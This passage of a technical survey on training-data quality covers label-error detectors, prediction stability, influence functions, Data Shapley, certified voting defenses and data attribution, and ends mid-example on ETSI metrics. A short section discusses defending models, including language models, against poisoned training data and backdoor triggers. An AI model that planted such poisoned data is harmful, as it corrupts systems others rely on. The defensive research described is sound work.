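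If the hospital sets the limit at 0.05 and only one ward, with 5 percent of the patients, switches to pounds, the share of weights above 120 rises by only 0.05 × 87 ≈ 4.4 percentage points, so there is no alert even though every weight from that ward is wrong. Checking each ward separately would reveal the problem, but more checks also produce more false alarms, and people who get too many false alarms stop reading the alerts. *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) presents a method meant to improve precision, the share of alerts that point to a real problem. In a case study at a large technology company, its precision was on average 2.1 times that of an earlier method.

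Even a precise system can't detect a wrong value that is plausible. If a nurse copies a weight of 70 kilograms from another patient's record, the value falls within the permitted range and doesn't visibly change the distribution. Comparing it with the weight from the patient's last visit, if there was one, might reveal the error. Wrong labels are even harder to detect, because "no cancer" is a permitted label for every photograph of a mole, so a checker has to look at the photograph to question the label.

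### Confident learning

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, use a model's predictions to find labels that are probably wrong. The method works with any model that gives a probability for each class:

1. Split the data into four parts. Train a model on three of them and have it predict the fourth, then repeat until every example has a prediction from a model that never saw its label. A model that had seen a wrong label might simply repeat it.
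2. For each class, take all the examples with that label and average the probability that the model gives to the class. This average is the threshold for the class.
3. For each example, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold, and choose the most probable if there are several. Count the examples in a table by recorded label and likely class.
4. Treat the examples where the two differ as suspects. The original experiments deleted them and retrained the model, but a team can also send them to reviewers.

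Suppose 1,000 photographs of moles include 100 labelled "cancer" and 900 labelled "no cancer". The model is cautious about the rarer class. It gives the photographs labelled "cancer" an average cancer probability of 0.40, and those labelled "no cancer" an average probability of 0.92 for "no cancer". These are the two thresholds, and the table might look like this:

| | Likely cancer | Likely no cancer | Below both thresholds |
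|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "cancer" | 54 | 6 | 40 |
| Labelled "no cancer" | 14 | 686 | 200 |

The 6 and the 14 photographs are the ones with suspect labels. They include a photograph labelled "no cancer" with a cancer probability of 0.45, even though the model gives "no cancer" a higher probability. Each class has its own threshold to catch cases like this, which checking only the model's most probable answer would miss.

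The table also gives an estimate of the total number of errors. Of the 60 "cancer" labels that the method could judge, 6 (10 percent) look wrong, which suggests 10 errors among all 100. Of the 700 "no cancer" labels it could judge, 14 (2 percent) look wrong, which suggests 18 errors among all 900. The total estimate is 28 wrong labels in 1,000, so a team could send reviewers the 28 most suspicious photographs instead of only 20.

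Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang proved that the method can find every wrong label exactly, even when the predicted probabilities are somewhat off, as long as the errors don't push any probability across a threshold. The proof assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. Annotators may mistake leopards for jaguars more often than for bathtubs, but every picture of a leopard must be equally likely to be labeled a jaguar. The clinic that recorded all its diseased patients as healthy breaks this assumption, because the chance of an error depends on which clinic the picture came from.

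### How many flagged labels are wrong

The survey of ten benchmarks described earlier used confident learning to flag labels for its online workers to review. Northcutt and colleagues report that on average 51 percent of the flagged labels turned out to be wrong. The share varied widely:

| Dataset | Flagged | Confirmed as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AudioSet (sound clips) | 307 | 275 (90%) |
| 20news (messages from online newsgroups) | 93 | 82 (88%) |
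| ImageNet (photographs) | 5,440 | 2,916 (54%) |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 275 | 54 (20%) |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 15 (15%) |

MNIST's share is low because it has so few wrong labels, not because the method worked badly. The method flagged only 85 of nearly 10,000 correct labels, or less than 1 percent, but even these false alarms outnumbered the wrong labels.

Some of the false alarms were unusual examples with correct labels. One was a photograph of a runway taken from inside a cockpit, labelled as an aeroplane, and another showed only part of an old sewing machine. Deleting such examples would make the dataset look tidier but reduce its coverage.

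Reviewing only the flagged labels saves a great deal of work; for ImageNet, it meant looking at 11 percent of the photographs. But it doesn't show how many wrong labels the method missed. The expert review of unflagged ImageNet labels mentioned earlier suggests that the number was large.

### High loss as a warning

Many teams use a simpler check, which is to look for examples with unusually high loss. The engineer who told Gopinath and colleagues about sending suspicious driving sequences back for correction finds them this way. In the most common version, the loss on an example is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the recorded label. The loss is about 0.1 at p = 0.9 and 4.6 at p = 0.01.

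The timing of this check matters because a model that trains for long enough also learns the wrong labels. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, using a version of CIFAR-10 in which online workers had got about 40 percent of the labels wrong. After two passes through the data, the model's predictions differed from 39.5 percent of the labels in the sample, close to the true error rate of 39.4 percent. After 40 passes, they differed from only 0.6 percent. By then the model had memorised nearly all the mistakes, so a team that relied on this check would have thought the dataset almost clean.

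Li and colleagues found a signal that survives. Training adjusts a model's parameters according to the gradient, which describes how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. For an example whose label has probability p, the gradient has the form

gradient = −(1 − p) · v

where v reflects how the model distinguishes the label from the other classes. As the model memorises the label, p approaches 1 and the gradient shrinks toward zero. Dividing the gradient by its own size removes the factor 1 − p and leaves a pattern showing which parameters matter most for that example. A cat mislabelled "dog" has a pattern that is typical of neither cats nor dogs. The method therefore tries out the most similar other label, here "cat", and flags the example if the new pattern fits that class better than the old one fitted its own.

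### Comparing the detectors

Li and colleagues compared their method with confident learning and with a simple ranking by loss. They used 11 combinations of image dataset and error type, and then removed the flagged examples and trained the model again:

| | Ranking by loss | Confident learning | Gradient pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Recall (rough) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
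| Test accuracy after retraining | 85.8% | 90.3% | 90.2% |
| Extra training needed | None | Four models | None |

(The recall figures follow from other averages in the paper, so they are approximate. For the ranking by loss, the team removed as many examples as the gradient method had flagged.)

Confident learning finds more of the wrong labels but also discards more correct ones, and the two effects roughly cancel out in the final accuracy. The gradient method takes 14 seconds for 5,000 images, compared with about 23 minutes to train the four extra models. It did less well on text, but still better than the other checks that use only the finished model.

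Removing the flagged examples raised test accuracy by an average of 11.5 points across 22 combinations, some of which used a second type of image model, and by as much as 47 points when 60 percent of the labels were randomly wrong. Removing the same number of examples at random changed accuracy by less than 2 points. But the team had trained the original models well past their best point so that they would memorise the errors. A developer who stopped earlier would have gained less from the removal. In the *CleanML* experiments, where wrong labels were mostly much rarer, automatic correction brought no overall benefit.

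Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, compared many more detectors. Each detector had to flag exactly as many examples as there were wrong labels, which makes precision and recall equal. With 1,000 wrong labels and 1,000 flags, for example, 700 correct flags give 70 percent for both. The most reliable method they tested averages the model's predicted probabilities over all of training, including the early passes before the model has memorised the errors. It then compares the average probability of the recorded label with that of the most probable alternative.

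| Dataset and errors | Share of wrong labels | Found by final loss | Found by confident learning | Found by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random | 20% | 91% | 91% | 93% |
| CIFAR-100, each class confused with one other | 20% | 51% | 62% | 82% |
| CIFAR-10, human errors | 9% | 66% | 70% | 77% |
| Clothing1M, errors from the web | 38% | 68% | 67% | 72% |
| Food-101N, errors from the web | 19% | 56% | 56% | 65% |

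The confident learning column shows the best result from four versions that use held-out predictions. Training more models to make those predictions often wasn't worth the extra computation. Pickler and colleagues suggest that these models may have been weaker because each had less training data.

All three methods found more than 90 percent of the random errors on CIFAR-10, but only 56 to 77 percent of the errors that came from people or the web. This is a problem for safety because random errors are the easiest to find but do the least harm. Li and colleagues saw the same pattern in photographs of 1,000 species. Their method recovered 97 percent of labels changed to a random species but only 49 percent of those changed to a related one. A melanoma labelled as a harmless mole is much more like a label changed to a related species.

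### When the checker shares the mistake

Confident learning checks each label with a model that wasn't trained on that label, but the model was trained on other labels from the same source. Suppose the 1,000 photographs are part of a larger collection that includes 100 melanomas of one rare type. Doctors mistakenly labelled 95 of them "no cancer" and labelled the other five correctly. A model that can recognise this type will learn to give such moles about a 0.95 probability of "no cancer". In the earlier example, the threshold for "likely no cancer" was 0.92, so the method would accept the 95 wrong labels and flag the five correct ones.

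If the team then deleted everything the method flagged, it would lose the only evidence that these moles are dangerous. Test accuracy would probably go up, because the test photographs have the same wrong labels.

In the Pickler benchmark, most of the detectors did no better than random guessing at finding wrong labels within one of the 14 classes in Clothing1M, a collection of clothing photographs from the web. In the part of the data with checked labels, that class had 149 correct labels and 1,185 wrong ones.

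The problem gets worse when models also supply the labels. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) trained hate-speech classifiers on labels from people or from language models. Classifiers trained on human labels made 2 to 14 percent of their mistakes with confidence above 90 percent. The range was 11 to 30 percent with labels from a GPT model and 21 to 39 percent with labels from a Qwen model. A team that used a classifier trained on model labels to check its data would therefore have less reason to trust the classifier's high-confidence predictions. Gopinath and colleagues point out that judging data with a checker depends on whether the checker's own data is good.

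### Language models as reviewers

A general language model is trained on much more than the dataset being checked, so it can sometimes catch errors that a model trained on that dataset would repeat. Shrestha (2026), in *When Do LLMs Actually Help With Data Quality?*, tested this on 500 Amazon product listings, after giving about half of them the wrong manufacturer. A simple rule that flagged every product whose title lacked the manufacturer's name caught all the errors, but it also flagged many correct labels, such as Symantec for "SYMC Backup Exec". GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, correctly linked many such names. It mostly erred by accepting wrong manufacturers whose names were unfamiliar but plausible.

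*Adjudicator* (2025) used several language-model agents to review 1,000 product listings, half of them with wrong categories. It also gave the agents a knowledge graph, a structured record of how the categories relate to one another:

| Task | Reviewer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers (Shrestha) | Simple rule | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Manufacturers (Shrestha) | GPT-4o-mini | 0.83 | 0.84 |
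| Categories (*Adjudicator*) | One language model | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Categories (*Adjudicator*) | Several agents | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Categories (*Adjudicator*) | Several agents and knowledge graph | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Adding more agents helped less than adding information from outside the labels. Even the full system caught only 3 of the 15 errors that the paper calls hierarchical, but these errors were too few to affect the overall score.

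Half of the labels in each test were wrong, so the reviewers' precision was higher than it would be in an ordinary catalogue. GPT-4o-mini found 84 percent of the wrong manufacturers and wrongly flagged about 17 percent of the correct ones. If 500 of 10,000 listings were wrong, it would flag about 420 of them and about 1,600 correct listings, so its precision would fall from 0.83 to about 0.2.

Newer models also struggle with subtle errors. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested how well leading models find faulty citations in legal texts. The models caught nearly all the crude errors. The hardest errors were citations that pointed to the wrong passage, and the models found only 36.5 to 60.6 percent of these in court opinions and 51.5 to 82.7 percent in lawyers' briefs. No model had both high recall on these errors and a low rate of false alarms.

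Reviewers are perhaps most useful for finding labels that people forgot to add. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators marked what short texts revealed about the speaker, and an expert later re-examined the cases where a language model had disagreed with them. The labels they had given were nearly always right, but in most categories the annotators had missed many, often about half. For example, one annotator overlooked that "This doesn't look vegetarian!" suggests a vegetarian speaker, but the model caught it. Missing labels in images seem harder to find. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) tested several methods for finding objects that annotators had failed to mark, and the methods missed up to 66 percent of the recoverable ones.

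Teams usually have a model flag labels that may be wrong and a person decide whether to change them. *LAMUS* (2026) did this with sentences from Texas criminal cases and reduced the estimated number of wrong labels by nearly a fifth, so most of the errors remained. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) found that teams can raise the precision of the flags by reviewing only those where the model is very confident, or by combining several models.

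Correcting a test set can change a model's score without changing the model. People who checked examples from two datasets for translating English into formal logic found errors in about 42 percent of them. According to *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), leading language models scored 11 to 23 points higher against the corrected answers.

### Checking the checker

The usual answer to the circularity is to have experts label a small sample independently and compare the checker's results with theirs. The sample has to include labels that the checker did not flag, because flagged labels alone show how many flags were false but not how many errors the checker missed. Suppose a checker flags 3,000 of 100,000 labels. Experts examine 300 of the flagged labels, chosen at random, and find that 180 are wrong. The checker's precision is therefore about 60 percent, and it has found roughly 1,800 errors.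 The experts also examine 600 randomly chosen unflagged labels and find that 12, or 2 percent, are wrong. At that rate, the checker would have missed about 1,940 errors among the 97,000 unflagged labels and found a little under half of the total.

The estimate is still rough. Twelve errors in 600 labels are compatible with a true error rate of about 1 to 3.5 percent, which puts the share of errors found between about 35 and 64 percent. A rare type of melanoma may not appear in the sample, so experts should also check the cases where a mistake would be most dangerous and report those results separately.

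A hand-picked sample can be misleading. Shrestha rewrote a prompt for a related task, deciding whether two listings described the same product, and tried it on 67 pairs that the model had previously got wrong and 50 others as a control. The new prompt corrected 28 of the 67 and introduced an error in only one of the 50. But on all 2,194 pairs, F1 fell from 0.948 to 0.914. The sample results suggested this could happen, because the old prompt had been right on 2,086 pairs, and getting one in 50 of those wrong would create about 42 new errors, more than the 28 it had fixed.

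Experts can also use a sample of checked labels to adjust the checker. Pickler and colleagues tried this with checked labels for 1 to 10 percent of the training data. It made little difference to the averaging method, but for a detector with more settings to choose, it cut the share of missed errors on one dataset from 44.5 to 26.2 percent. Very small samples sometimes made the results worse. On a table of mushroom records, the averaging method missed 0.2 percent of the errors before the team adjusted it with about 60 checked examples, and 12 percent afterward.

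Statistical corrections can combine a few expert labels with many from a language model. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) examined the conclusions researchers draw from text labelled this way. The corrections greatly reduced false findings but raised the risk of missing real ones by up to 60 percentage points compared with pooling the labels. Using only a moderate random sample of human labels gave a better balance between the two errors.

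An expert sample provides an independent check on the labels only if the experts have information that the original annotators lacked. For the 95 mislabelled melanomas, the team would need biopsy results, because other dermatologists might make the same mistake from the photographs.

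## Measuring how much a model depends on particular data

A team that finds a wrong label still doesn't know whether it matters. Many errors change no predictions, while a few may change how a doctor treats a patient. To tell which errors matter, the team has to work out how the model would have turned out with different data. Researchers have methods for measuring the effect of changes such as drawing a new sample, removing one example, removing the few most influential examples, or letting an attacker insert some. Each method applies a version of Meyer and colleagues' definition, under which a prediction is robust if it stays nearly the same for every dataset the team might plausibly have had.

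### Retraining on resampled data

The most direct test is to train the model again on different data and compare its predictions for the same person. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, recommend this for every new clinical model. Few teams can afford to collect a second dataset, so they imitate one by bootstrapping:

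1. Draw N records at random from the N in the dataset, putting each one back after drawing it. Some records come up several times, and about 37 percent don't come up at all.
2. Repeat the whole model-building procedure on this sample, including any automatic choice of inputs or settings.
3. Use the new model to predict the risk of everyone in the original dataset.
4. Do this at least 200 times and compare each person's new predictions with the original one.

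Riley and Collins applied the test to a dataset of 40,830 heart-attack patients, of whom 2,851 died within 30 days. The models used seven facts about each patient, such as age and previous heart attacks, to predict the risk of death.

| Training data and method | Average change in predicted risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 40,830 patients, logistic regression | 0.3 points | No patient's average change exceeded 2 points |
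| 300 patients, logistic regression | 3 points | A patient at 50% could get anything from 10% to 80% |
| 752 patients, penalised regression | 1.9 points | A patient at 40% usually got 20% to 60% |
| 752 patients, random forest with default settings | 4.7 points | A patient at 10% could get anything from 0% to 50% |

An average score would not have shown most of this. The penalised model's AUC stayed between about 0.74 and 0.79 across the bootstrap samples, while the risk it predicted for some patients tripled. The choice of algorithm also matters. When Riley and Collins limited the depth of the trees in the random forest, its average change fell to 1.9 points on the same 752 patients.

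The problem can be severe in small studies. *MRI-based radiomics prediction of somatostatin receptor ligand response in acromegaly* describes a model, trained on only 49 patients, that uses brain scans to predict whether a drug will help people with a growth-hormone disorder. On average, 26.3 percent of 1,000 bootstrap models classified a patient differently from the original model. For six patients, most of the bootstrap models disagreed with the original.

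Bootstrapping draws every new sample from the same dataset, so it cannot recover data from crashes that destroyed their own recorders or correct a clinic's labels if they are all wrong.

### Differences between training runs

Two models can also differ when nobody has changed the data, as D'Amour's team showed by changing the random seed. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, measured the two effects separately. They simulated patients whose true risks they knew and trained each type of model 100 times. With 500 training examples, every type was right about 72 to 74 percent of the time. For patients with a true risk of 40 to 50 percent, the middle 95 percent of predictions covered these ranges:

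| What changed between runs | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| A new sample of 500 patients | 26 points | 49 points |
| A new sample of 5,000 patients | 8 points | 15 points |
| Only the seed, with the same 500 patients | 0 points | 14 points |

Miller and Blume call the effect of the seed comparable to that of new data. That seems too strong for the samples of 500, where the seed's effect was less than a third as large. But 14 points is still a large difference when its cause has nothing to do with the patient.

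Seeds also make it hard to measure the effect of a single example. Suppose predictions for a patient vary between runs with standard deviation s, and a team trains m models with the example and m without it. The difference between the two groups' average predictions has a standard error of s√(2/m). To detect an effect of s/10 at two standard errors, the team needs √(2/m) = 0.05, so m = 800. Testing one example therefore takes 1,600 training runs.

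Unstable predictions lead to unstable decisions only if they cross the decision threshold. If 30 of 100 retrained models recommend treatment for a patient and 70 don't, a randomly chosen pair will disagree about 42 percent of the time. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) measures how often a pair agrees, here 58 percent, and calls this self-consistency. In the heart-attack data, the treatment threshold was near 7 percent, and the neural networks varied most for patients far above it, so much of the variation would not have changed anyone's treatment.

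*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that medical models disagree mostly on particular cases, which a hospital could send to a doctor. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) points out that many equally accurate models can exist and still agree about nearly everyone, so the problem may be smaller than the number of models suggests.

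Averaging the predictions of many models makes them steadier but harder to explain, because each model uses the inputs differently. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Matijevic, 2026) instead trains a single network to stay close to the predictions of models trained on bootstrap samples of the data. The network's predictions were steadier than with ordinary training, but less steady than with averaging.

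### Influence functions

Retraining a model once for every example is too slow for most datasets. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from robust statistics that estimates the effect of removing an example without any retraining. Imagine giving a training example z slightly more weight. The parameters with the lowest average loss then shift slightly, and calculus gives the rate of the shift. Removing z is the same as lowering its weight by 1/n, so the loss on a test case t changes by about

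(1/n) · ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, and the Hessian H describes how sharply the average loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values. An example has a large influence on a test case if the model fits the example badly, the test case depends on the same parameters, and few other examples constrain those parameters.

The mean is the simplest model, with one parameter. For squared error, the formula gives a change in the mean of (mean − z)/n when a value z is removed. The nurse's mole widths with one lost decimal point, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 80 millimetres, have a mean of 20.4. The formula predicts that removing the 80 will lower the mean by 59.6/5 ≈ 11.9. The mean actually falls by 14.9, to 5.5, because the exact calculation divides by n − 1. With 55,000 examples, the difference between dividing by n and by n − 1 would be negligible.

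The error becomes serious again when a team removes a whole group. For the mean, adding up the individual estimates gives only (n − k)/n of the true effect of removing k of n values. If one clinic supplied 40 percent of the data, the estimate would capture 60 percent of the effect of leaving it out. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) added a correction for groups that brought the estimates closer to the truth in linear models.

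Koh and Liang checked their estimates on MNIST's handwritten digits. They took a digit that a logistic regression model had misclassified, then retrained the model without each of the 500 most influential training images in turn. The predicted and actual changes matched closely. Neural networks are harder because they break the method's assumptions that the loss has a single lowest point and that training reaches it. Koh and Liang found that the estimates were still useful for a small network, but they checked this by continuing training from the finished model instead of starting afresh. The check therefore left out differences between random seeds, which can be larger than the effect of one image.

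The amount of computation is another obstacle, because H has a trillion entries for a model with a million parameters. Koh and Liang avoid writing it out by using approximations that require computation proportional to the number of parameters.

A hospital investigating a missed melanoma could use influence estimates to find the training photographs that contributed most to the mistake, then have a dermatologist examine them. Those photographs may be correctly labelled. In one of Koh and Liang's examples, a correctly labelled image of a 7 lowered the model's predicted probability that another 7 was a 7, because the model treated the two images as very dissimilar.

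### Data Shapley

Removing one example at a time gives misleading results when examples overlap. If a dataset contains two copies of a photograph, removing either changes nothing, so both appear worthless. *Data Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) avoids this by averaging an example's contribution over every possible subset of the other examples. The method is adapted from the Shapley value in game theory, which divides a team's earnings among its members.

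Let V(S) be the test score of a model trained on the subset S. The value of example i is

φᵢ = (1/n) · Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

The sum runs over every subset S that leaves out i, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of those subsets that are the same size as S. Ghorbani and Zou leave the constant in front open, and choosing 1/n makes the values add up to the total gain from training. They show that only this formula, up to the constant, meets three conditions: an example that never changes the score gets zero, two examples that always contribute equally get the same value, and values for separate scores add up.

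Suppose A and B are copies of one photograph and C is a different one:

| Training photographs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (guessing) | 50% |
| A alone, or B alone | 70% |
| C alone | 60% |
| A and B | 70% |
| A and C, or B and C | 80% |
| A, B and C | 80% |

A adds 20 points to an empty set. It adds nothing to B alone and 20 points to C alone, an average of 10. It adds nothing to B and C together. Its value is therefore (20 + 10 + 0)/3 = 10 points, and B has the same value by symmetry. C adds 10 points to every subset, so its value is also 10. The three values add up to the total gain of 30. Removing one photograph at a time would have given A and B values of 0 and C a value of 10, and a developer who deleted both A and B because of those zeros would have cut accuracy to 60 percent.

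The values are less helpful for choosing which data to keep. All three photographs have the same value, but A and C together give 80 percent accuracy while A and B give only 70.

An exact calculation is impossible for any real dataset, since even 30 examples have more than a billion subsets. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) proposes several faster approximations. Ghorbani and Zou put the examples in random order, add them one by one, record how much each improves the score, and average over many orders. In each order, they stop adding examples once the score is close to that of the full dataset. This still takes a great many training runs.

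In their experiments, wrongly labelled examples had some of the lowest values, and checking the lowest-valued examples first found the errors faster than removing examples one at a time. They also valued the data that 22 British health centres contributed to models that predict cancer. Nottingham's data had a clearly negative value for colon cancer, meaning that it made the model worse on average. Age was the best predictor elsewhere, but in Nottingham the ages of healthy and diagnosed patients did not differ significantly. Ghorbani and Zou suspect that Nottingham's patients differed from the rest, but the centres averaged only about 145 patients each, so chance may also have contributed. If the difference is real, deleting Nottingham's data could raise the national score but make the model worse for people in Nottingham.

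A Shapley value is only as reliable as the test set used to calculate V. If the training and test photographs share a labelling mistake, the mislabelled training photographs will get high values and the few correctly labelled ones will get low values. This is a concern because, according to *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024), people increasingly treat the method as a standard tool for judging data quality, particularly in fields such as healthcare.

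### How little data it takes to reverse a conclusion

Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, look for the smallest share of a dataset whose removal would reverse a study's conclusion. (The breakdown point, by contrast, concerns replaced records, not removed ones.) They applied the measure to well-known studies in economics:

| Finding | Records removed to reverse the direction | Records removed for a significant opposite result |
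|---|---|---|
| Small loans slightly lowered business profits in Mexico (not significant) | 1 (0.01%) | 15 (0.09%) |
| Winning a lottery for public health insurance in Oregon made poor health less common | 156 (0.67%) | 224 (0.96%) |
| Cash payments raised spending by poor households in Mexico | 697 (6.6%) | 986 (9.4%) |

The Mexican loan study covered 16,561 households. Its estimate was so close to zero that it is not very surprising that removing one household could change its sign. The effect of removing 15 is more worrying, because without them a researcher would have reported strong evidence that the loans raised profits.

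Collecting more data doesn't necessarily make a result less dependent on a small share of the records. If an estimate is 0.01σ, where σ is the spread of the individual records' influence on it, then with a million records its standard error is σ/1,000. The estimate is ten standard errors from zero and looks certain. But if the influences follow a bell curve, dropping the most influential 1 percent of records shifts the estimate by about 0.027σ, however large the dataset is, and that is more than enough to reverse its sign. Broderick and colleagues advise researchers to be more careful about applying such results to other populations, but don't advise discarding them.

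Trying every subset is impractical. With 400 records and a one-second analysis, checking every group of four would take 33 years. Broderick and colleagues therefore use influence estimates to rank the records, remove the top ones and rerun the analysis once. A reversed conclusion proves that the result is fragile, but if the conclusion holds, removing a different subset might still have reversed it. The estimates can also be wrong. In one complicated model of the loan data, removing the selected records raised a quantity that was predicted to fall.

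Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) found in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* that several such shortcuts can miss fragility even in simple linear regression, partly because one outlier can hide another. The only method that passed all their tests removes the most influential record, repeats the analysis and then looks for the next one. For linear regression, an algorithm called ACRE also gives guaranteed upper and lower limits on how far the result can move. *Robustness of OLS to sample removals* (2025) notes that it is still unclear whether these limits stay close together when the regression is fragile.

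The measure also works on rankings of AI systems. On Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that removing 0.003 percent of the votes, or one or two in a set of 50,000, could change which model ranked first. The top models were nearly tied, so the change in ranking is weak evidence about their quality, but a company that chose a model because it ranked first would be relying on a result that a few votes could reverse. Rankings from MT-bench, which used expert judges and carefully written questions, were less sensitive to removing data.

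### Guarantees from separate models and a vote

A search for influential records can prove that a result is fragile but not that it is robust. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) proved that finding the smallest successful attack on a given prediction is NP-complete even for simple linear classifiers, so no fast general method is known. Its tool instead calculates a number of changes to the training data that are guaranteed not to alter the prediction. On census data, this number was zero for the median person but above 500 for 5 percent of people.

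Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, avoid the difficulty by changing the training method. They split the training data into k separate parts, train one model on each, and let the models vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part using only the example's contents, such as the sum of an image's pixel values. Inserting or removing an example therefore changes the training data of only one model, which affects at most one vote.

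Suppose 250 models vote on a photograph, 160 for "cancer" and 90 for "no cancer", a gap of 70 votes. Inserting or removing one training example can change at most one model's vote, which narrows the gap by at most two. So 35 such changes could tie the vote at 125 each. Levine and Feizi break ties in favour of the class with the lower number in the program's list. If that class is "cancer", the answer is safe against 35 changes, and otherwise against 34. Altering an example counts as removing one and inserting another, and the two may land in different parts of the training data, so the guarantee covers only 17 altered examples.

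By the same reasoning, if an attacker has already planted up to 34 examples in the file, the vote gives the same answer as it would have without them, even if nobody knows which examples they are.

The price is accuracy, because each model sees so little data:

| Dataset | Number of models | Accuracy | Changes tolerated for half of the test images | Training time on one processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
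| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 | 2.2 hours |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 70.2% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 250 | 55.7% | 5 | 2.4 hours |

(The times follow from the average time per model. Developers can train the models in parallel, but they also have to run all of them for every prediction.)

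Using more models raises the highest possible guarantee, which is half the number of models, but it also makes each model weaker and the votes closer. With 250 models on CIFAR-10, half of the images had no guarantee of being classified correctly after just six changes to the training data. The trade-off is much better if only the labels are in doubt, because each model can then learn from all the images and take only its labels from its own part of the data. With 1,000 models, this version was 89 percent accurate on CIFAR-10 and tolerated 392 changed labels for half of the images.

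Accuracy falls most on rare cases. If a dataset has 20 photographs of a rare melanoma and a developer splits it into 250 parts to train a model on each, at least 230 of the models will be trained without any of those photographs. The vote will then almost certainly miss this melanoma, with a certificate that a few more photographs would not change the answer. A guarantee of stability can therefore also mean that a model won't learn from a small number of important examples.

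*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) later strengthened the method's guarantee somewhat by using each example to help train several models in a planned pattern. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that such voting schemes may already be close to the best possible, if a conjecture about the least data needed to learn a task is true.

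The vote also protects against backdoors, because an attacker must poison some training data to make a trigger work, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains. But it is hard to see how large language models could use the vote. To guarantee an answer against the 250 poisoned documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues, a developer would need at least 500 models that all agree, each trained on about 1/500 of the text.

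### Tracing a language model's answers to its training text

For large language models, researchers mostly work on data attribution, which means estimating which training documents contributed to an answer. Many data attribution methods adapt influence functions, with further approximations of the Hessian. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes two main ways to test these methods.

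One way to test an attribution method is to train new models on random subsets of the data and check how well the method's scores predict their outputs. The linear datamodeling score is the correlation between the predicted and actual outputs. Differences between the models' random seeds lower this score even for a perfect method. If seeds caused half of the variance in the retrained models' outputs, a perfect method would score √0.5 ≈ 0.71. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) shows how to correct for this noise and for the bias from using a limited number of subsets, so that the test takes substantially less compute.

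Even so, the test suits only small models. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) reports retraining language models from scratch without the 20, 50 or 100 examples that its method ranked highest. If the ranking is right, the new model should assign a lower probability to the original answer. The 100 examples made up 0.6 percent of the data, so the whole training set had fewer than 20,000 examples. The paper reports this check for only four passages. Its main results rely on a substitute that needs less computation, which measures how the model's answer changes after extra training on the chosen examples. Adding an example at the end of training may not have the same effect as leaving it out from the start.

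In the other kind of test, researchers plant documents whose effects they can recognise. *DataDignity* (2026) uses invented encyclopedia articles, so a model can't have learned their contents anywhere else. The team trained existing language models further on the articles and asked them five questions about each article. An attribution method then had to find the source of each answer among all the articles, including decoys written to look like the source.

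This gives a clear right answer, which real training text rarely does. Thousands of web pages may give the dose of a common drug, and removing any one of them would probably not change the model's answer. A page that supports an answer also may not have caused it. A model might give the right dose because of a table that appeared many times in its training data, while the attribution method points to an article that happens to use the same words.

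*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) proposes a more practical standard: whether attribution helps developers make better decisions about training data at the same cost. The paper warns that the documents that have influenced a model most so far are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next. The ranking also can't identify documents that should have been in the training data but weren't. If a model recommends a dangerous dose because its training data never mentioned the drug, an attribution method will still list the most influential documents, but deleting them all might not make the answer any safer.

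## Quality scores, standards and legal requirements

The methods in the previous section all need a trained model, and some need hundreds. A hospital buying a dataset, or a regulator checking one, usually has to judge it with much less work. Standards bodies have therefore published scores that a team can calculate mostly from the data, and the European Union has made data quality a legal requirement for some AI systems.

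### ETSI's formulas

*Data Solutions (DATA); Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026), a technical report from the European standards organisation ETSI, defines 18 metrics and gives formulas for them. Some metrics, such as accuracy and completeness, concern the values in a dataset, while others, such as lineage and confidentiality, concern how an organisation manages the data. The report is not binding, but ETSI recommends turning its definitions into a formal specification.

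Completeness is the share of required values that are present:

completeness = values present / (records × required fields)

ETSI's example is a log of five readings from an industrial pump:

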